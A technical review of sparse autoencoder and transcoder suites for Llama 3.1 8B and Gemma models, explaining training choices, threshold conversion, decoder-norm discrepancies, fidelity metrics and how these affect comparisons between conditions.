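The suite has two dictionaries at each of four positions in each of the 32 layers. The dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output are SAEs. Those at the fourth position are transcoders, which read the normalised residual stream that enters the MLP and predict the MLP's output. Strictly speaking, the suite therefore consists of 192 SAEs and 64 transcoders.

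| Position | Letter in file names | 32,768 latents (8x) | 131,072 latents (32x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | R | all layers | all layers |
| Attention output | A | all layers | all layers, but not recommended |
| MLP output | M | all layers | all layers |
| Transcoder | TC | all layers | all layers |

The widths are 8 and 32 times the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, and researchers usually call them 32K and 128K. L15R-8x is the 32K dictionary on the residual stream at layer 15, which is the sixteenth layer because the numbering starts at zero. The configuration in Neuronpedia's *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*, for example, pairs L4R with the activations of "blocks.4", and the first layer is block 0. In their model card, however, He and colleagues describe L15R as the 15th residual stream.

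The model card advises against using the 128K attention dictionaries because many of their latents are inactive. He et al. saw the same problem in GPT-2 Small, whether they took activations from before or after the attention sublayer's output matrix. They guessed that attention outputs contain too few features for a wider dictionary to split.

OpenMOSS later traced the problem to a different cause, the low-rank structure of attention outputs, in an August 2025 paper listed in the news for its *Llamascopium* software library. The outputs vary mostly along far fewer directions than the 4,096 available. A latent that starts out pointing in an unused direction will rarely be strong enough to fire, so training rarely improves it. The paper's remedy is to start the latents within the directions in use. Llama Scope predates this remedy, so the 32K dictionaries are the better choice for studying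 attention outputs, and researchers have no good second width for checking their results.

### Training data and scale

Llama Scope trains its autoencoders on SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and questions from Stack Exchange. It cuts each document to 1,024 tokens, adds a start-of-text token at the front, and leaves the activations of the start and end tokens out of training. As with Gemma Scope, a researcher should drop those tokens before comparing conditions.

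The replication script in OpenMOSS's *Language Model SAEs*, an earlier version of the library, uses 0.8 billion tokens for a 32K dictionary and 1.6 billion for a 128K one. Gemma Scope used five times as many, with 4 billion for its dictionaries of 16,384 latents and 8 billion for those of 131,072. Llama Scope also needed much less storage, because its code computes activations during training instead of saving them to disk first.

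Before training, He and colleagues multiplied the activations at each position by a constant, so that their average length became $\sqrt{4096} = 64$:

$$x \leftarrow x \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

The constant is the same for every token, so unusually long activations stay unusually long. At layer 7, the average length of a raw activation is about 5.9, which makes the constant about 10.8. After training, He et al. adjusted the biases so that the dictionary can take raw activations as input.

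### TopK

TopK controls sparsity directly. The encoder computes a non-negative value $v_i(x)$ for every latent, and only the $K$ largest survive:

$$v_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big((W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})_i\big), \qquad f_i(x) = \begin{cases} v_i(x) & \text{if } v_i(x) \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss is the reconstruction error alone, with no penalty and no $\lambda$ to tune. Setting $K$ to 50 gives an L0 of 50. This makes layers easier to compare, because Llama Scope has the same target L0 at all 32 layers, whereas Gemma Scope's L0 varies.

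He and colleagues changed the standard method in three ways.

**Decoder norms in the ranking.** A latent with value $v_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ adds a vector of length $v_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ to the reconstruction. If the directions can have any length, a small value with a long direction can contribute as much as a large value with a short one. The usual solution is to reset every direction to length one after each training step. Llama Scope instead lets the lengths vary and ranks the latents by $v_i \lVert d_i \rVert$. A latent with value 2 and a direction of length 2 then ranks above one with value 3 and a direction of length 1, because it adds a vector of length 4 rather than 3.

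He and colleagues made this choice because resetting the lengths is usually combined with removing the part of each gradient that would change them, and they suspect that this removal adds noise to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights.

Llama Scope starts with $K$ at 4,096 and lowers it to 50 over the first tenth of training, which is about 160 million tokens for a 128K dictionary. When $K$ was fixed at 50 from the start, some latents did not fire until halfway through training. A latent outside the top $K$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient. In a 32K dictionary, the higher starting $K$ lets up to 12.5% of the latents learn from each token, compared with 0.15% at the end.

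**Conversion to a threshold.** After training, He and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold $\theta$, chosen so that 50 latents fire on average over the training text:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{number of latents with } v_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert > \theta\,\big] = K$$

The result is a JumpReLU dictionary with one threshold for all latents, whereas Gemma Scope learns a threshold for each latent during training. For the 128K residual-stream dictionary at layer 7, the threshold is about 0.169. A shared threshold cannot be raised for one latent alone, so a latent that often has moderately high values when its feature is absent may fire on many irrelevant tokens.

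### A worked example of the conversion

With TopK, whether a latent fires depends on how strong the other latents are. The following example uses invented values for three latents on two one-token texts, with $K = 2$ and all directions of length one.

| Latent | Value in text 1 | Value in text 2 | Fires under TopK | Fires with a threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | text 1 | text 1 |
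| B | 3 | 3 | both | both |
| C | 2 | 2 | text 2 | both |

Latent C has the value 2 in both texts. Under TopK, it is inactive in text 1, where A and B are stronger, and active in text 2, where A has dropped to 1. With the threshold, it is active in both.

Suppose that one condition consists of texts like text 1 and the other of texts like text 2. Under TopK, C has a firing rate of 0 in the first condition and 1 in the second, so it appears with A at the top of a list of differences, even though only A has changed. A researcher might then interpret C, steer with it and build an explanation around a concept that is equally present in both conditions. The threshold removes this error, though a latent whose activation is close to the threshold can still appear to switch on, as in Gemma Scope.

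There is also a constraint on the list as a whole. If a researcher encodes one token per text, TopK activates exactly $K$ latents in every text (provided that at least $K$ have positive values). The firing rates in each condition then add up to $K$, so the differences must cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(p_i^A - p_i^B\big) = K - K = 0$$

Every increase in firing rate comes with decreases elsewhere, even if the only real change is that one condition contains an additional feature.

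The conversion has to survive loading to be of any use. Neuronpedia lists the layer 4 dictionary as JumpReLU, whereas Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, describe the 128K dictionary that they used at layer 15 as TopK with $K = 50$. This may be only a difference in wording, but two groups who load the same file in these two ways would get different firing rates. The easiest check is to count the active latents on a few hundred ordinary tokens:

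- Exactly 50 on every token means that the software is applying TopK.
- A count that varies around 50 means that it is applying the threshold correctly.
- An average far from 50 suggests that the threshold is missing or that the activations have the wrong scale.

Scale could plausibly cause trouble because the threshold must be in the same units as the values. The current version of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* has a setting for whether to fold the activation scale into the weights on loading. At layer 7, a threshold in the wrong units would be off by a factor of about 11.

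In an ablation, He et al. found that the conversion had little effect on overall quality. It mostly affects latents near the cut-off, which add the least to the reconstruction, so it can change how often particular latents fire while leaving the averages almost unchanged.

### The decoder-norm discrepancy

He and colleagues describe a last processing step that should make the decoder directions as easy to use as Gemma Scope's. They divide each direction by its length and multiply the latent's encoder weights and bias by the same number:

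$$d_i \leftarrow \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2}, \qquad v_i \leftarrow \lVert d_i \rVert_2\, v_i$$

The reconstruction does not change.

Presa and Oliveira measured 40 latents, including two chosen at random, in the 128K residual-stream dictionary at layer 15. The latents' lengths ranged from 0.87 to 2.14, whereas every latent they measured in Gemma Scope had a length of 1.000.

The model card does not mention decoder norms. The notes in the *Language Model SAEs* repository list unit decoder norm as an example of a property that can be imposed after training. The settings for the released layer 7 dictionary leave the norms free and take them into account when determining which latents fire. Most likely, the released files contain the weights from before rescaling, and He and colleagues rescaled them when loading them for their own evaluations. Other software may not do this, but a researcher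 can check whether the norms are 1 by computing the length of each decoder direction after loading.

The discrepancy matters when ranking latents by activation size. The next example takes the two extreme lengths and combines them with invented activations.

| Latent | Length of direction | Difference in mean activation, as loaded | The same after rescaling | Difference in firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
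| P | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Q | 2.14 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.30 |

As loaded, P ranks above Q by difference in mean activation, but rescaling reverses the order because each unit of Q's activation adds much more to the reconstruction. The longest direction that Presa and Oliveira measured is about 2.5 times the shortest, so two latents can swap ranks if their differences in mean activation are within that factor of each other.

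Firing rates and Cohen's $d$ stay the same because neither depends on scale. The cosine similarity between two decoder directions, which is commonly used to match latents across dictionaries, doesn't depend on scale either.

This assumes that the software compares the threshold with $v_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, as in training. If it compares the threshold with $v_i$ alone, firing rates change too. For example, a latent with a direction of length 2.14 and a value of 0.1 has a contribution of 0.214, so it should fire in a dictionary with a threshold of 0.169. With the incorrect comparison, it wouldn't fire, because 0.1 is below the threshold.

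Presa and Oliveira raise the issue because of steering. They divide each direction by its length, multiply it by a coefficient and add the result to the residual stream. Their coefficients were between 8 and 14 for Llama and between 200 and 1,200 for Gemma, and they attribute the gap mainly to the decoder norms. This can't be right, because after dividing by the length, the added vector's length equals the coefficient in both models. The gap is more likely due to Gemma's longer activations, which average 149 in length at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, for instance, compared with about 5.9 at layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B. Presa and Oliveira's advice to report both the coefficient and the norm is still sound.

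### Evaluations

**TopK and ReLU.** He et al. compared their TopK dictionaries with standard ones that use ReLU and an L1 penalty. TopK gave a more accurate reconstruction for a given number of active latents, as expected, since it does not shrink activations the way an L1 penalty does.

**Inactive latents.** He et al. aimed for about 10% of latents to be inactive over 100,000 tokens, or about 13,000 latents in a 128K dictionary. They did not add the extra loss term that other groups use to revive dead latents because they rarely found it necessary, though their later warning about the 128K attention dictionaries shows that it sometimes was.

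A latent that is inactive in this sense may not be dead, since one that fires on average once in 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size. The figure for inactive latents is therefore not comparable with Gemma Scope's, which uses a cut-off of one token in 10 million. It does suggest that with 100,000 tokens per condition, perhaps a tenth of the dictionary will not fire in either condition.

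To study the effect of width, He and colleagues looked at how related latents are arranged in the 32K and 128K dictionaries. They found a latent for Brexit only in the 128K dictionary. They conclude that a wider dictionary can contain features that the narrower one lacks, as well as dividing existing latents into finer ones.

If a researcher compared British news from 2012 and 2019 using the 128K dictionary, the Brexit latent could be among the latents that differ most. With the 32K dictionary, the difference would have to appear in broader latents, perhaps for British politics or the European Union, or remain in the reconstruction error. The researcher might then conclude that the later articles are just more political.

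This is a single example, and the 128K dictionary is not just wider. It was also trained on twice as much text, which gives rare topics more chance to acquire a latent. The language model may still represent Brexit even though the 32K dictionary has no Brexit latent, and a combination of several 32K latents might identify it.

He and colleagues trained the SAEs on documents of at most 1,024 tokens and found that L0 rose from 50 to 55 on longer texts. The increase appears only because the SAEs use a threshold, since TopK would have kept L0 at 50. This 10% increase is small, but it affects comparisons between short and long texts because the average latent fires more often in long ones regardless of their content. Cutting all texts to the same length, preferably below 1,024 tokens, avoids the problem.

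Llama Scope has no dictionaries trained on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama Scope paper found that the base dictionaries transferred well to that version at every layer tested except 31, the last. Layer 31 may be an exception because its output leads directly to the prediction of the next token, which instruction tuning is meant to change.

Presa and Oliveira relied on this transfer when they used a base dictionary at layer 15 to look for emotion and style features in the instruction-tuned model. Their choice was reasonable because layer 15 is far from the exception. As with Gemma Scope, though, a base dictionary may lack latents for features learned during tuning, and Llama Scope provides no way to check whether it does.

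### Later releases from OpenMOSS

Llama Scope 2, despite its name, is for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* dates the suite to April 2026. As Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains, it combines transcoders with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which breaks an attention sublayer into many sparse units. Together they stand in for both the attention and MLP sublayers, so researchers can trace how features at one layer give rise to features at later layers.

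Llama Scope 2 also uses different levels of sparsity. The example in OpenMOSS's documentation is a transcoder with $K = 128$, while the Lorsa units that Neuronpedia shows for the first layer have $K = 64$. The new suite cannot be used to independently check a feature found in Llama 3.1 8B because it was built for a different language model.

### Llama Scope and Gemma Scope compared

The two suites match best at a width of 131,072, which is available at every layer and site of both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but the suites' other design choices still differ at this width. Presa and Oliveira compared the suites using dictionaries of this width, with an L0 of 50 for Llama and 81 for Gemma.

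The published fidelity scores cannot show which suite is more accurate, because they divide the reconstruction error by different quantities. Llama Scope reports explained variance (EV), which uses the squared length of the activation:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}$$

Gemma Scope's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) instead divides the average squared error by the average squared distance from the mean activation $\bar{x}$. The average squared length of an activation equals the squared length of $\bar{x}$ plus the average squared distance from $\bar{x}$. Suppose these are 100, 40 and 60, and the average squared error is 15. If every activation has the same length, the Llama Scope formula gives 1 − 15/100 = 85%, while Gemma Scope's 1 − FVU is 1 − 15/60 = 75% for the same dictionary. A dictionary that always returned $\bar{x}$ would score 40%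 with the Llama Scope formula and 0% with Gemma Scope's. To compare the suites, a researcher would have to recompute both scores with the same formula.

Precision matters less, but it can affect latents close to the threshold. Llama Scope uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 0.169 are about 0.001 apart. A latent that close to the threshold may fire in 16-bit but not in 32-bit, so both conditions should run at the same precision.

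| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each latent | TopK in training, then JumpReLU with one shared threshold |
| L0 | several levels, with the canonical dictionary closest to 100 | 50 |
| Widths | 2^14 to 2^20 | 2^15 and 2^17 |
| Training text | Google's own, similar to the first Gemma models' pretraining data | SlimPajama (public) |
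| Training tokens | 4 to 16 billion | 0.8 or 1.6 billion in the replication script |
| Precision in training | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| Attention site | outputs of the heads, before the output matrix | output of the whole sublayer |
| Length of decoder directions | 1 | 1 according to He and colleagues, 0.87 to 2.14 as measured by Presa and Oliveira |
| Fidelity formula divides the error by | squared distance from the average activation | squared length of the activation |

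## Gemma Scope 2 on Gemma 3

Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe close to the original one, with JumpReLU, the same three sites and decoder directions of length one. The main changes to the SAEs address four weaknesses of the first suite.

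| Change | Weakness in the original suite |
|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty with a target L0 | L0 varied from layer to layer |
| Extra penalty on very frequent latents | A few latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens |
| Matryoshka training | General latents split or developed gaps in wide dictionaries |
| A chat-trained version of every dictionary | Instruction-tuned dictionaries covered three layers of one model and had seen no conversations |

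### A penalty with a target

The original penalty, $\lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, always favours fewer active latents. The new penalty favours a chosen number, $L_0^\star$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^\star} \big(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

This penalty differs only in scale from the squared penalty that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tried. With a target of 50, the penalty is as follows.

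| Active latents | Original penalty | New penalty | Effect of one more latent on the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40λ | 4λ | −0.8λ |
| 50 | 50λ | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 60λ | 4λ | +0.8λ |
| 100 | 100λ | 100λ | +4λ |

Below the target, the new penalty rewards extra latents, unlike the original. An extra latent usually improves the reconstruction a little, so training should settle slightly above the target. McDougall and colleagues chose the factor $2/L_0^\star$ to make the gradient at twice the target roughly match the original's. In the published formula, however, the two penalties are equal at that point, and the new one's gradient is four times as large. Values of λ are therefore not directly comparable between the two suites.

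Neighbouring layers should now have similar L0s. If so, a list of differentially active latents should no longer include those that appeared only because their layer had an unusually dense dictionary, and the number of listed latents in each layer should be easier to trust. This is an inference, since McDougall and colleagues did not test comparisons between conditions.

The formula may also have a side effect because it applies to each token separately. Two tokens with 25 and 75 active latents each incur a penalty of 25λ, even though their average is 50. If the training code follows the formula, it will tend to raise the thresholds of latents that fire on tokens with many active latents. Those latents would then be slightly less likely to appear in a comparison.

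### Very frequent latents

An L0 penalty does not specifically discourage latents that fire very frequently. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand.

In a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the firing rate. If $q_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, the penalty has the form

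$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i \left(1 + \frac{q_i}{q_0}\right)$$

where $q_0$ sets the rate at which the extra term becomes important. With $q_0$ at 10%, the latent that fires on half of all tokens costs 0.5 × 6 = 3λ, while the 500 rare ones together cost about 0.5λ.

They tested this penalty on dictionaries with 131,072 latents at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. It largely removed the very frequent latents and barely changed the firing rates of the rest, but made reconstruction slightly worse. They were unsure whether this was an improvement, because training might have split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret.

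Gemma Scope 2 combines this kind of penalty with the L0 target. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They do not say whether the released dictionaries were trained with that version, so some very frequent latents may remain.

Some of the lost latents may have tracked something real. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that most high-frequency latents have a partner that points in the opposite direction and never fires at the same time. Retraining from a different random start gave different latents but recovered the same subspace, which suggests that the language model carries a signal there.

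A ranking by difference in mean activation should change the most, with rarer latents replacing very frequent ones at the top. If a frequent latent tracked a real difference between the conditions, that difference might now be spread over several rarer latents or end up in the reconstruction error. These predictions are also inferences.

### Matryoshka training

Feature absorption occurs because it reduces the number of active latents. Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for female names and a specific one for "Lily". If the specific latent's direction also includes the general concept, that latent can reconstruct "Lily" by itself. The general latent then stops firing on "Lily", although it still fires on "Mary" and "Jane".

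Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a way to prevent this, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, as must the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up all the errors:

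$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \sum_{m} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Early latents take part in every reconstruction, so training pushes them towards broad concepts. Later latents can specialise.

A simplified calculation shows why this discourages absorption. Let the activation for "Lily" be the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for female names in general and the other for what is specific to Lily. Suppose there are just two nested dictionaries, and only the larger one contains the Lily latent.

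| | Both latents fire | Only the Lily latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Error of the smaller dictionary | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary loss, with λ per active latent | 2λ | λ |
| Matryoshka loss, with λ per active latent | 1 + 2λ | 2 + λ |

Absorption always lowers the ordinary loss, but it lowers the Matryoshka loss only if λ is greater than 1, because the smaller dictionary needs the general latent to fire on "Lily".

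Bussmann and colleagues tested the method at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents with smaller ones of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 nested inside. Both these dictionaries and the baseline used the BatchTopK activation function, which keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens rather than for each token separately.

| At an L0 of 40 | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
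|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on a spelling task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. The drop in absorption is large for such a small loss in reconstruction, but the spelling task tests only one kind of concept.

On its project page, Google DeepMind presents Matryoshka training as a way to detect more useful concepts and fix flaws in SAEs. McDougall and colleagues mention it only briefly and do not give the nested sizes. They show that latents early in the order fire more often on average, as expected, though the order does not strictly follow frequency. Bussmann and colleagues' figures may not apply exactly to Gemma Scope 2, which uses JumpReLU on a different language model. McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

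With less absorption, general latents should be more likely to enter a comparison. Suppose 60 of 100 texts in condition A contain a female name, and in 40 of those the name is "Lily". In condition B, 20 of 100 texts contain a female name, but never "Lily". With absorption, the general female-name latent doesn't fire on "Lily", so it fires in 20 texts in each condition and drops out of the comparison because its difference is zero. Without absorption, it fires in 60 and 20 texts, a difference of 0.40, which equals the Lily latent's.

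The list would then contain both the general latent and the specific one, so the top 100 latents might cover fewer than 100 distinct concepts. The numbers are invented and the conclusion is an inference. The method also does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Coverage and choosing a dictionary

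Gemma Scope 2 provides a small set of dictionaries for every layer and a larger set for four layers of each model. The table applies to all five model sizes, to base and instruction-tuned models, and to all three sites, except that only the residual stream has the million-latent width.

| Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16,384 and 262,144 | 10 and 100 |
| Four, at depths of 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% | 16,384, 65,536, 262,144 and about a million | 10, 50 and 150 |

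The four layers are 5, 9, 12 and 15 in the 270M model; 7, 13, 17 and 22 in the 1B; 9, 17, 22 and 29 in the 4B; 12, 24, 31 and 41 in the 12B; and 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B.

For features related to behavioural traits, the developers recommend residual-stream dictionaries at these four depths, with 262,144 latents and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60. The model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* also recommends the 65,536 width. This is general guidance, and the developers present no comparison of conditions to support it.

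A researcher searching every layer cannot follow this advice, because SAEs with an L0 near 50 exist only at the four depths. They could find candidate latents there and repeat the search at all layers with an L0 of 100, but they would then have to match the candidates to latents in the denser SAEs. At most layers, checking a result at another sparsity level means going from an L0 of 100 to 10, a much bigger jump than between neighbouring levels in the original suite.

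File names give L0 as small, medium or big instead of a number. "Small" covers 10 to 20, so two dictionaries with that label can differ by a factor of two. The configuration file saved with each dictionary has the exact figure. The quick-start code for the 4B instruction-tuned model specifies layer 12 in the four-depth folder, but that folder should contain only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Layer 12 is in the folder that covers all layers.

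The suite also includes transcoders for every layer and some dictionaries that span several layers. Crosscoders, for example, learn one set of latents for the residual stream at all four depths. A feature that persists through the model could then have one latent instead of one per layer.

### Dictionaries for the instruction-tuned models

Smith and colleagues suspected that the original suite's dictionaries for instruction-tuned models, which were not trained on real conversations, lacked features specific to chat. They tried training new dictionaries on real model responses and, separately, training the existing ones further on the same responses.

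Both approaches made harmful requests easier to detect from the latents, and neither was systematically better. The improvement closed only about half the gap to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on labelled activations. Smith and colleagues recommended fine-tuning because it was easier.

Fine-tuning can also require far less data. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral 7B and fine-tuned it on 5 million tokens from the chat version. It performed about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Without any fine-tuning, base dictionaries also worked well on the chat versions of Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat tuning.

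McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and generated responses with the Gemma 3 models. They then fine-tuned every base dictionary on the results. Each latent therefore starts fine-tuning with the same direction and number it had in the base dictionary. Unless fine-tuning changes it a lot, a researcher can compare latent 1,000 before and after instruction tuning without searching for its counterpart.

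If the language model and the dictionary both change, either could have caused a difference. Running the tuned model's activations through the base dictionary as well separates the two effects. These firing rates, for two latents on the same texts, are invented.

| Latent | Base model, base dictionary | Tuned model, base dictionary | Tuned model, tuned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 12% | 12% |
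| Q | 5% | 5% | 12% |

The change in P comes from the language model, because the dictionary stays fixed. Q changes only when the dictionary changes, so the tuned dictionary may be better at detecting Q's concept in chat text. The figures do not show that the tuned model uses the concept more.

Comparisons that use the new dictionaries should be more likely to include latents for chat features, such as ways of refusing a request. However, fine-tuning adds no latents, so a new chat feature has to take over an existing one, probably one that chat text seldom activates. The same latent number could then refer to different concepts before and after fine-tuning. This is an inference, but a researcher can check a pair of latents that share a number by comparing their decoder directions and the texts that activate each most strongly.

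A latent that fires only in the tuned model may still represent a concept that the base model also has. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* studied dictionaries trained jointly on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and found that the L1 penalty made many concepts appear to be chat-only. Gemma Scope 2 does not use that penalty, but its thresholds can also hide a weakly active concept.

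### A study of fine-tuning

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used Gemma Scope 2 to study what further training changes. The starting point was Gemma 3 1B after instruction tuning, although Chopra calls it the base model. Chopra fine-tuned four copies, each on one task:

- MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
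- WildJailbreak, used to train refusals of harmful requests
- a set of tool calls written in JSON

The tool-calling set had 50 training examples and the others had 2,000 each. Chopra recorded residual-stream activations on held-out examples before and after training, and encoded both with the same instruction-tuned dictionaries. These dictionaries came from layers 7, 13 and 22, in three widths, all with a medium L0. The table gives the cosine similarity between activations before and after training, first for the raw activations and then for the latents of the 262,144-wide dictionary.

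| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that meaning changes substantially even though the activations stay stable. Some of the gap between the two similarities may come from how they work. Activations often share a large component that is the same for every token, and the decoder bias can absorb this component, so the latents may not include it. If that component has length 5 and the rest has length 1, the raw similarity would be 25/26, or 0.96, even if the rest had turned by 90 degrees. Latents near their thresholds can also switch on or off after a small change in the activation. Subtracting the average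 activation first, and comparing the result with random changes of the same size, would give a fairer baseline.

To find which latents had changed, Chopra extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, then added a small step along each direction to the original activations to see which latents switched on or off. Chopra kept the directions that switched unusually many latents and took the ten most affected latents for each. A language model then sorted these latents into categories using Neuronpedia's automatically generated descriptions.

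Safety training gave 30 affected latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task gave more at layer 7. Chopra takes this as a sign that safety training mainly affects early layers. But each total is ten times the number of directions kept, so the comparison is between three directions and one. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite, since safety training changed the latents more at layer 22 than at layer 7.

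The results by width are more useful for choosing a dictionary. At layer 22, wider dictionaries usually had a smaller share of latents categorized as "collateral", meaning they had no apparent connection to what fine-tuning was meant to teach.

| Task | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents | 262,144 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 3 of 20 |
| MultiNLI | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
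| WildJailbreak | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Tool calling | 17 of 40 | 13 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

For tool calling, the share of the most affected latents that were unrelated to the training was over 40% with the narrowest dictionary and 12% with the widest, using the same fine-tuned model and texts. Chopra suggests that wider dictionaries separate concepts more cleanly. That is plausible, but the counts are small and the pattern does not hold at layer 7, where the unrelated share for GSM8K rose from 3 of 10 to 5 of 10.

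### Gemma 4

Google has since released Gemma 4, with models from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters (Gemma Team, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). As of August 2026, Google's Gemma Scope page listed suites only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a study of how models refuse biosecurity requests, therefore had to train its own Gemma 4 dictionary.

Several individuals have published dictionaries for Gemma 4:

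- Chanin, in *Gemma 4 SAEs*, offers a Matryoshka dictionary with about 131,000 latents for layer 30 of the 31B model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page dates the release to June 2026 and lists another, with about 65,000 latents, for layer 17 of the small E2B model.
- Kruger, in *60 Layers of Interpretability*, covers all 60 layers of the 31B model with TopK dictionaries of 43,008 latents and a $K$ of 64.
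- shaw (2026), in *gemma-loupe*, covers the 35 text layers of E2B, using English web text for training.

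## A spelling test on dictionaries of different widths

*A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used spelling to test Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, covering every dictionary with 16,384 latents (16K) or 65,536 latents (65K). Because a word's first letter is known, the test can measure how often a latent fails to fire when it should. This is hard to tell for most concepts, since nobody can list every token on which the latent should fire.

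### The test

The prompts contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. Each new word was a single token, and Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation at that token.

For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which fits one direction in the activations, and tested it on words left out of its training. They then picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one latent, or at most a few, stood out clearly.

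They scored each latent as a classifier. Precision is the share of the tokens on which it fires that really start with the letter. Recall is the share of the tokens starting with the letter on which it fires. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The latents did worse than the probes in every dictionary. The kind of error depended on L0:

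| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low L0 | high | low |
| High L0 | low | high |

Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50–100 in layers 13 to 25. The canonical dictionaries, with an L0 near 100, are therefore denser than ideal for this task in the first half of the model. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 at the lowest L0 available.

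These errors affect a comparison between conditions in a predictable way. Suppose a concept is present in a share $c_A$ of the texts in condition A and $c_B$ in condition B. If a latent fires on a share $r$ of the texts with the concept (its recall) and a share $q$ of those without it, the difference in firing rate is

$$p^A - p^B = (r - q)(c_A - c_B)$$

If the concept appears in 80% of texts in one condition and 40% in the other, a perfect latent would show a difference of 0.40. A latent with $r = 0.6$ and $q = 0.01$ would show 0.24. These errors make a real difference look smaller, but they cannot reverse it as long as $r$ is larger than $q$. The formula assumes that $r$ and $q$ are the same in both conditions, which is not always true.

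### Two latents for "L"

Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L in the 16K dictionary at layer 0 with an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on those that start with a capital "L".

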